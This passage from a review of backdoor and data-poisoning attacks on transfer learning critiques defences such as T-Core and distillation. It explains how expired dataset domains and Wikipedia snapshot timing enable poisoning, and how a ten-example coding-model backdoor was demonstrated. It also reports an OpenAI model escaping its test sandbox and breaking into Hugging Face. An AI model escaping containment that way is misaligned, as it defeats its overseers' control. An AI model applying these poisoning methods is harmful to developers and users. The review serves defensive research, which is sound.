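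Repairing the classifier alone worked badly, even with clean data. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues applied sharpness-aware fine-tuning to a poisoned traffic-sign classifier using 10% of the clean data, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 21.9%. The method was designed for whole networks, so this result shows the difficulty of repairing only the classifier more than a fault in the method.

Instead of looking for poison, the researchers look for a few images and channels that are almost certainly clean and build up from there. They call the method Trusted Core Bootstrapping, or T-Core, and it has four stages:

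1. **Choosing seed images.** Train a classifier on all the target data and record each image's features at several layers. Within each class, keep only images that belong to the largest cluster at every layer. Of these, select the 1% of the class whose nearest neighbours change least from layer to layer.
2. **Expanding the trusted set.** Give the trusted images random wrong labels, and train the classifier on these and the untrusted images together. Clean untrusted images resemble the trusted ones, so the model starts to get them wrong as well. The images with the highest loss are therefore likely to be clean. Add them and repeat, by default until 20% of the dataset is trusted.
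3. **Filtering the encoder.** Damage the model's accuracy by changing only its normalisation settings, which scale and shift the output of each channel. Then use the trusted images to learn which channels do most to restore accuracy. Keep the best 90% and reset the rest to random weights.
4. **Training the final model.** Train the classifier and the reset channels on the trusted images, and gradually add more images that the model fits well. Stop at 90% of the dataset.

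Towards the end, stage 4 gives preference to images that are still hard to learn, assuming that models learn poison easily. This is somewhat inconsistent with the paper's criticism of other defences for making the same assumption. By then, however, the method has set aside most of the clean images, so the rule only has to separate poison from clean images that are hard to learn.

The seed images contained no poison in 212 of 225 tests. The tests covered seven attacks on the target data, as well as attacks that put an encoder's trigger in that data, with 10% to 30% of the attacked class poisoned. On CIFAR-10, with the default 20% of the class poisoned, the expanded set of 10,000 images contained at most seven poisoned images.

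The next table shows results for the whole method when only the encoder was poisoned. DRUPE is a variant of BadEncoder designed to be harder to detect, and STL-10 is an image dataset of everyday objects with only 5,000 labelled training images.

| Encoder attack | Pre-training data → target data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | CIFAR-10 → GTSRB | 80.8% → 90.9% | 99.6% → 3.9% |
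| BadEncoder | CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 76.6% → 55.2% | 98.5% → 4.3% |
| DRUPE | STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 71.1% → 63.9% | 80.5% → 1.6% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 75.3% → 56.7% | 44.9% → 3.1% |
| Saha's patch | ImageNet → ten ImageNet classes | 82.9% → 72.4% | 36.5% → 0.4% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet → ten ImageNet classes | 82.4% → 72.8% | 58.5% → 1.0% |

Attack success also stayed below 10% when only the target data were poisoned and when one attacker used the same trigger in both places. When two attackers acted independently, each one's success rate was nearly always below 10%.

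T-Core lowers accuracy more than the paper suggests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues write that accuracy improved in most cases, with STL-10 as the exception, which they attribute to its small number of images. When only the encoder was poisoned, accuracy rose in nine of 17 tests and fell in the other eight, including every test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All nine gains were on traffic signs or house numbers. These gains may have little to do with the defence itself, because T-Core trains a tenth of the encoder's channels while the undefended model trains none.

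How well T-Core works also depends on when it stops adding images. In a test with a blended trigger, stopping at 90% of the data let in 13 poisoned images and the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time, while stopping at 95% let in 88 and raised the success rate to 79.4%. A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned can't be sure that 90% is safe.

An attacker who knows the method can also design a trigger that makes images look like good seed images. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255 brightness levels, attack success after the defence was 5.7%. At 12 levels it was 21.5%. At 16 levels it was 92.5%, because 38 poisoned images had entered the seed set. This attacker had access to both the encoder and the target dataset, far more than someone who poisons only source data would have.

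The whole process took 18 minutes for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 encoder. Peak graphics memory is listed as below 5 GB in the text but as 5,312 MB in the measurements. Computing power is therefore a smaller obstacle than data. If the traffic-sign team's 500 photographs covered ten classes equally, 1% of a class would be half a photograph. But the team took the photographs itself, so it could treat them all as trusted and start with the encoder filter.

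### Distillation into a new model

A developer can also replace the poisoned model, the teacher, with a new model, the student, trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs on clean data. Saha and colleagues proposed this method, called knowledge distillation, for encoders. It relies on the trigger being absent from the clean data.

Lee and colleagues tested whether backdoors pass from a ResNet-50 teacher to a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet. Four ordinary backdoors succeeded 97.7% to 100% of the time in the teacher but no more than 0.8% of the time in the student.

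They then designed a backdoor to survive distillation. Its trigger is a feature that some ordinary images already have, such as a common pattern in one corner or arrangement of light and dark across the picture. The attacker gives the wrong label to training images that have the feature, but leaves the images themselves unchanged. The clean data used for distillation also contain the feature, so the student is repeatedly trained on the teacher's wrong answers and learns them. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the feature to another image.

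| Backdoor | Teacher: attack success | Student: attack success | Student: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.1% | 0.1% | 71.0% |
| Blended pattern | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70.4% |
| Natural feature in one corner | 99.95% | 96.2% | 68.5% |
| Natural feature of the whole image | 100% | 96.7% | 70.1% |

With a smaller teacher and student, the two natural-feature backdoors succeeded 94.8% and 99.0% of the time in the student. The abstract's figure of "above 96%" is slightly too high for one of the four results.

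The researchers also checked whether ordinary images activate the channels behind each backdoor. The eight channels most important to a warping trigger had an average activation on clean images around the 1st percentile of all channels, compared with above the 50th for the natural features. Fine-Pruning removes inactive channels, so it removes few of those behind a natural-feature backdoor. On ResNet-50, the attack based on the whole image still succeeded 100% of the time after Fine-Pruning, and the attack based on the corner succeeded 43.6% of the time.

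When the distillation data contained no images of the attacker's class, the success rate of both attacks fell to 0%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor needs support in the clean data. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a student model that never sees a class is unlikely to predict it, with or without a backdoor.

The attacker must control the labels of 3% to 5% of the training set, or about 40,000 to 65,000 images for ImageNet. In these experiments, the attacker also trained the teacher. The mislabelling lowered the ResNet-50 teacher's clean accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, which a developer could notice if they had a clean model for comparison.

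Distilling an encoder is closer to transfer learning than distilling a finished classifier is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried it on encoders poisoned with BadEncoder and DRUPE, using clean images equal to 20% of the target dataset. With an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, distilling on target images usually worked when the target task was classifying traffic signs. It reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 99.6% to 1.6%, although accuracy fell from 80.8% to 69.3%. On house numbers, the attacks still succeeded 32% and 50% of the time, even though they were not designed to survive distillation. The researchers suggest that photographs of house numbers, which often contain stray digits, expose enough of the backdoor for the student to copy it.

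### Whether a low success rate means removal

An attack success rate measures how a model responds to one trigger at one point in time. The rate can fall to zero because training has erased the backdoor, or because the backdoor remains in the model but the part that used it no longer does.

When Min and colleagues applied linear probing to a heavily poisoned model, retraining only its classifier, attack success fell below 5%. The encoder's weights did not change, so anything the encoder had learned from the poisoned data was still available to the next classifier.

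Feature Shift Tuning changes the encoder but may not remove its response to the trigger. In Min and colleagues' plots of the repaired model, triggered images form a separate group, away from the attacker's class. The trigger apparently still affects the encoder's features but no longer makes them resemble those of that class. A small number of poisoned images in later training might restore the link between the trigger and the class.

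In Jin and colleagues' Poison-then-Hide attack, fine-tuning on clean data restored a suppressed backdoor. The attacker had chosen the weights to allow this recovery, which a defender repairing a model would not normally do. The result therefore proves that a backdoor can return without new poison, but it doesn't show how common this is after purification.

Sanderson and colleagues' three-stage experiment on language models points the other way, since later poison failed to revive the suppressed backdoor.

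A direct test would be to train a repaired model and a never-poisoned model on the same few poisoned examples and compare how fast they learn the backdoor. If the repaired model needed 10 examples and the clean one needed 100, the repair would have left most of the backdoor in place, even if the attack's success rate had started at zero in both models. The results reported above for pruning, attention distillation and Feature Shift Tuning do not include this comparison. The comparison matters most to a team that plans to keep training its model on new photographs, especially if some come from the web.

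## Evidence from real datasets and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far began with source data or a source model that an attacker had already corrupted. Reports about real systems often combine four claims that need separate evidence: attackers can reach source data, someone has put harmful data there, a trained model absorbed it, and a model adapted from that one misbehaved because of it. The evidence is strong for the first claim and gets weaker with each later one. In the traffic-sign case, proof that a stranger could replace photographs in the neighbouring country's collection would not show that anyone had done so, let alone that the team's classifier misreads signs as a result.

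### Buying the domains behind dataset links

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, usually with a caption for each, and every developer downloads the images separately. This spares the maintainer storage costs and problems with privacy or copyright. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can exploit the delay between listing and downloading. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can serve a new image at every listed address on it. The captions stay the same.

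The researchers used two data centres to look up the domains in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and then checked whether it was for sale. The table shows six of the datasets. The last column is the share of each dataset an attacker could buy for $1,000, multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Number of images |
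|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | about 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | about 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | about 232,000 |

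The shares are lower bounds, and the paper reports them slightly inconsistently. For $1,000, the text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79%, but the table gives 0.01% to 0.61% for the ten datasets. Older datasets have lost more of their domains, but the same money buys far more images in the newer ones because they are much larger. The larger number matters if an attack depends on how many images are poisoned rather than their share.

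An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of any of the datasets for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, far more than the 300 Carlini and Terzis needed for their backdoor. Even a new dataset is vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

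Buying a domain affects only developers who download the images afterwards. To find out how many still do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message instead of an image, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset's addresses. They found more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, over a period the paper gives as six months in one place and twelve in another.

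They then tested whether changing images alone was enough, since an attacker who buys a domain cannot write false captions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they chose captions that already named the class they wanted and whose images were on domains costing $1,000 in total, then replaced 1,000 of those images. A model trained on this data misclassified the targeted picture as intended 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag an innocent picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. They trained only one model and did not adapt it to a new task. The effect might well carry over to linear probes, as it did in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack.

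### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use periodic snapshots instead of the live site. Even if moderators reverse a malicious edit within minutes, it stays in the training data permanently if the snapshot program copies the article first.

The program copies English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying takes nearly a day, but the order of the articles and the pace hardly change between snapshots. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of when an article is copied. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversed edits had lasted longer than an hour. By combining the timing estimates with the data on how long edits lasted, they calculated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would reach the snapshot.

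The researchers did not test this by editing Wikipedia. They left out bans and limits on how fast one user can edit, which would lower the figure, and repeated attempts on the same article, which would raise it. The paper describes the result as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but it is easier to interpret as the chance that one edit ends up in a snapshot. For the gibberish backdoor, 250 documents were enough. Getting that many altered articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits at this rate, and moderators would probably notice that many.

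The same calculation for other languages gave rates between 0.95% and 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35 non-English Wikipedias studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because a small encyclopedia takes less time to copy and the timing is more predictable. How much this matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the training set. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but makes up only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied collection.

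### Which weaknesses have since been fixed

Dataset maintainers can guard against expired domains by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file is altered. Six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, began to do this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. When the option is on, the program discards every image that has changed since the maintainer computed its hash.

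Rejecting every image whose hash has changed makes the dataset much smaller. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, so a strict check would discard 62% of the available images, nearly all of them probably harmless. This gives developers a reason to leave the check off. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match one.

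As of May 2024, three datasets published after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. Hashes also don't help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainer computed them.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot weakness, but the paper reports no change to the process. It proposes copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them if moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections that trusted moderators make during that time. Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language models train on, because it has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

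### Harmful data found in public collections

If an attacker had used the expired-domain method, both the domain's owner and its images would have changed after the dataset's release. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains where both had changed. In CC-3M, they found one among the domains with more than ten images. A speculator had bought it and was serving an advertisement in place of every picture. Two other domains looked suspicious but still had the same owners.

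LAION-400M was harder to check because, by August 2022, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one image that differed from the original. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. If they had checked 3,000 domains chosen at random, finding no attack would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the 4.2 million were malicious, which still allows for about 4,200. The search is therefore good evidence against widespread poisoning by this method, but the researchers could easily have missed a single attacker with a few domains.

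Other audits of training data have found plenty of harmful material that nobody added to influence a model. Carlini and colleagues cite one that found pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M, and another that found hate speech and sexual content in Common Crawl even after filtering. Some vandalism must also get into Wikipedia snapshots by chance, given how long many bad edits last. These cases show that unwanted content reaches training data and survives filtering, but not that anyone has tried to plant a backdoor.

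### Malicious files and poisoned weights

Hugging Face and similar websites let anyone publish a model or dataset, including a poisoned one. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes model poisoning as something that has already happened "in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration whose creators uploaded a model that looked just like the real one but had been altered to state falsehoods. This showed that a public site accepted an altered model, but it isn't evidence that anyone built a product on the model and was harmed.

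Many reports of "malicious models" concern ordinary malware. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* distinguishes the risk of sending data to someone else's server from the risk of malicious code in the files that come with a model. Some older formats for storing weights, such as Python's pickle, allow such code to run when a program opens the file. This malware attacks the developer's computer and is unrelated to what the model learned. Poisoned weights need no executable code, so a virus scanner has no malicious code to detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes malicious code from learned behaviour. Counts of malicious uploads that ignore this distinction do not measure how common poisoned weights are.

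Attacks that use malicious datasets can also be mistaken for data poisoning. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a security test escaped from its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the attack involved a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which allowed it to run code on the site. This was not data poisoning, because the attack did not require anyone to train a model on the dataset.

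### The demonstration with ten examples

Also in July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to give it a backdoor. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the software security company Semgrep. She announced the backdoor on social media, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*. The details come from news coverage that credits The Register.

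Digital Trends reports that she first fine-tuned a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, even when a user had told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on any machine running it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

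This was a demonstration, not an incident. Paxton-Fear ran the fine-tuning herself, so she didn't have to get poisoned data past a dataset's maintainers or guess how somebody else would train. Dir.bg mentions her ten examples alongside the few hundred documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but those documents were scattered through billions of tokens of clean text. Neither news report gives the number of clean examples used with the ten, so the poisoning rate could have been anything up to 100%. The reports also don't name the model or give the rate at which it wrote flawed code before the attack. The most important omission for transfer learning is whether the flaw would survive if another developer fine-tuned the model on clean data.

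A second-hand summary can easily make the result sound worse than it was. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) says the model itself executed remote code, but according to Digital Trends, the model wrote code with a weakness that somebody could later exploit.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about training a few hundred backdoored models, argues that cheap fine-tuning attacks of this kind are unrealistic and that a model poisoned so naively would be unlikely to reach production. This is plausible for a company that tests models thoroughly, but less so for a small team that downloads a modified version of a well-known model. Evidence that such attacks are possible is growing. AISLE altered five open-weight models by fine-tuning, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and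 model checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Neither example establishes how often attackers do this.

### Tracing misbehaviour to source data

When a chatbot repeats a false claim that someone planted on hundreds of websites, the cause is data poisoning only if the model learned the claim in training. The chatbot may instead have found it through a web search. An investigator can check by asking the same question with search switched off. Testing an older model whose training data predate the websites also helps. If the chatbot repeats the claim only with search on, removing the pages should solve the problem without retraining.

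To establish that the damage passed through transfer learning, the investigator would also have to show that the harmful items were in the source data the developer used, that the source model responded to them, and that the adapted model misbehaved in a way that a clean source model, adapted the same way, did not. Researchers could make this comparison in the experiments described in earlier sections because they trained both models. For a commercial model, an outsider usually has neither the source data nor a clean version of the model. The misbehaviour alone does not prove an attack, since Microsoft notes that innocent failures in a model or its training process can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

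### Whether developers check what they download

PubFig and FaceScrub had published hashes of their images before Carlini and colleagues studied expired domains, so anyone downloading the datasets could have checked the images. But when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, they found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes, and the PubFig script required a separate step to do so. The other ten scripts would have accepted a replaced image without warning.

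Evidence about models is more impressionistic because it comes from security specialists' accounts of common practice, not surveys. These accounts give no figure for the share of developers who check where a model or its source data came from. AISLE, which sells a security platform, writes that people typically decide to trust a model after running it on some samples and checking that the output looks right. That test would miss any well-made backdoor. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, describes Western companies that run Chinese open-weight models on their own machines to keep their data private. This protects them from a dishonest server operator but not from behaviour already in the weights.

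### What a lack of confirmed cases can show

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) stated that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. Semgrep sells security tools and has little reason to play down such a threat, which gives the statement some credibility. Carlini and colleagues likewise knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

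How reassuring this is depends on the chance that somebody would discover and publicise an attack. If that chance is p for each poisoned model, and there are N such models, the probability of no confirmed case is

(1 − p)^N

assuming that the discoveries are independent. If p were 50%, five poisoned models would all escape notice only about 3% of the time. If p were 1%, even 50 poisoned models would all go unnoticed about 61% of the time.

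The value of p is high for availability attacks on popular models, so the lack of reports is good evidence that these are rare. It is much lower for backdoors, which ordinary use may never trigger and detectors often miss. Banerjee, in a post for a policy institute's newsletter, points out that poisoned data can leave no obvious trace in the finished model. A company that found a backdoor might also prefer to fix it without disclosing it. The lack of confirmed backdoors is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare, but it is no reason to suppose that hidden ones exist, particularly when attackers can get easier and more predictable results from ordinary malware and stolen passwords.

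Better records would make the absence of cases more informative. Semgrep argues that nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to predict its behaviour, and calls for independent auditors and standards for documenting a model's origin. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees about the remedy but argues that the emphasis should be on integrity rather than inspection, which calls for a verified history of the model, reproducible training, and files that reveal tampering. With such records, an investigator who found a poisoned dataset could identify the models trained on it and the models adapted from those. Files that reveal tampering are not enough, though, because a publisher that unknowingly trained on poisoned data would put a valid signature on a poisoned model.
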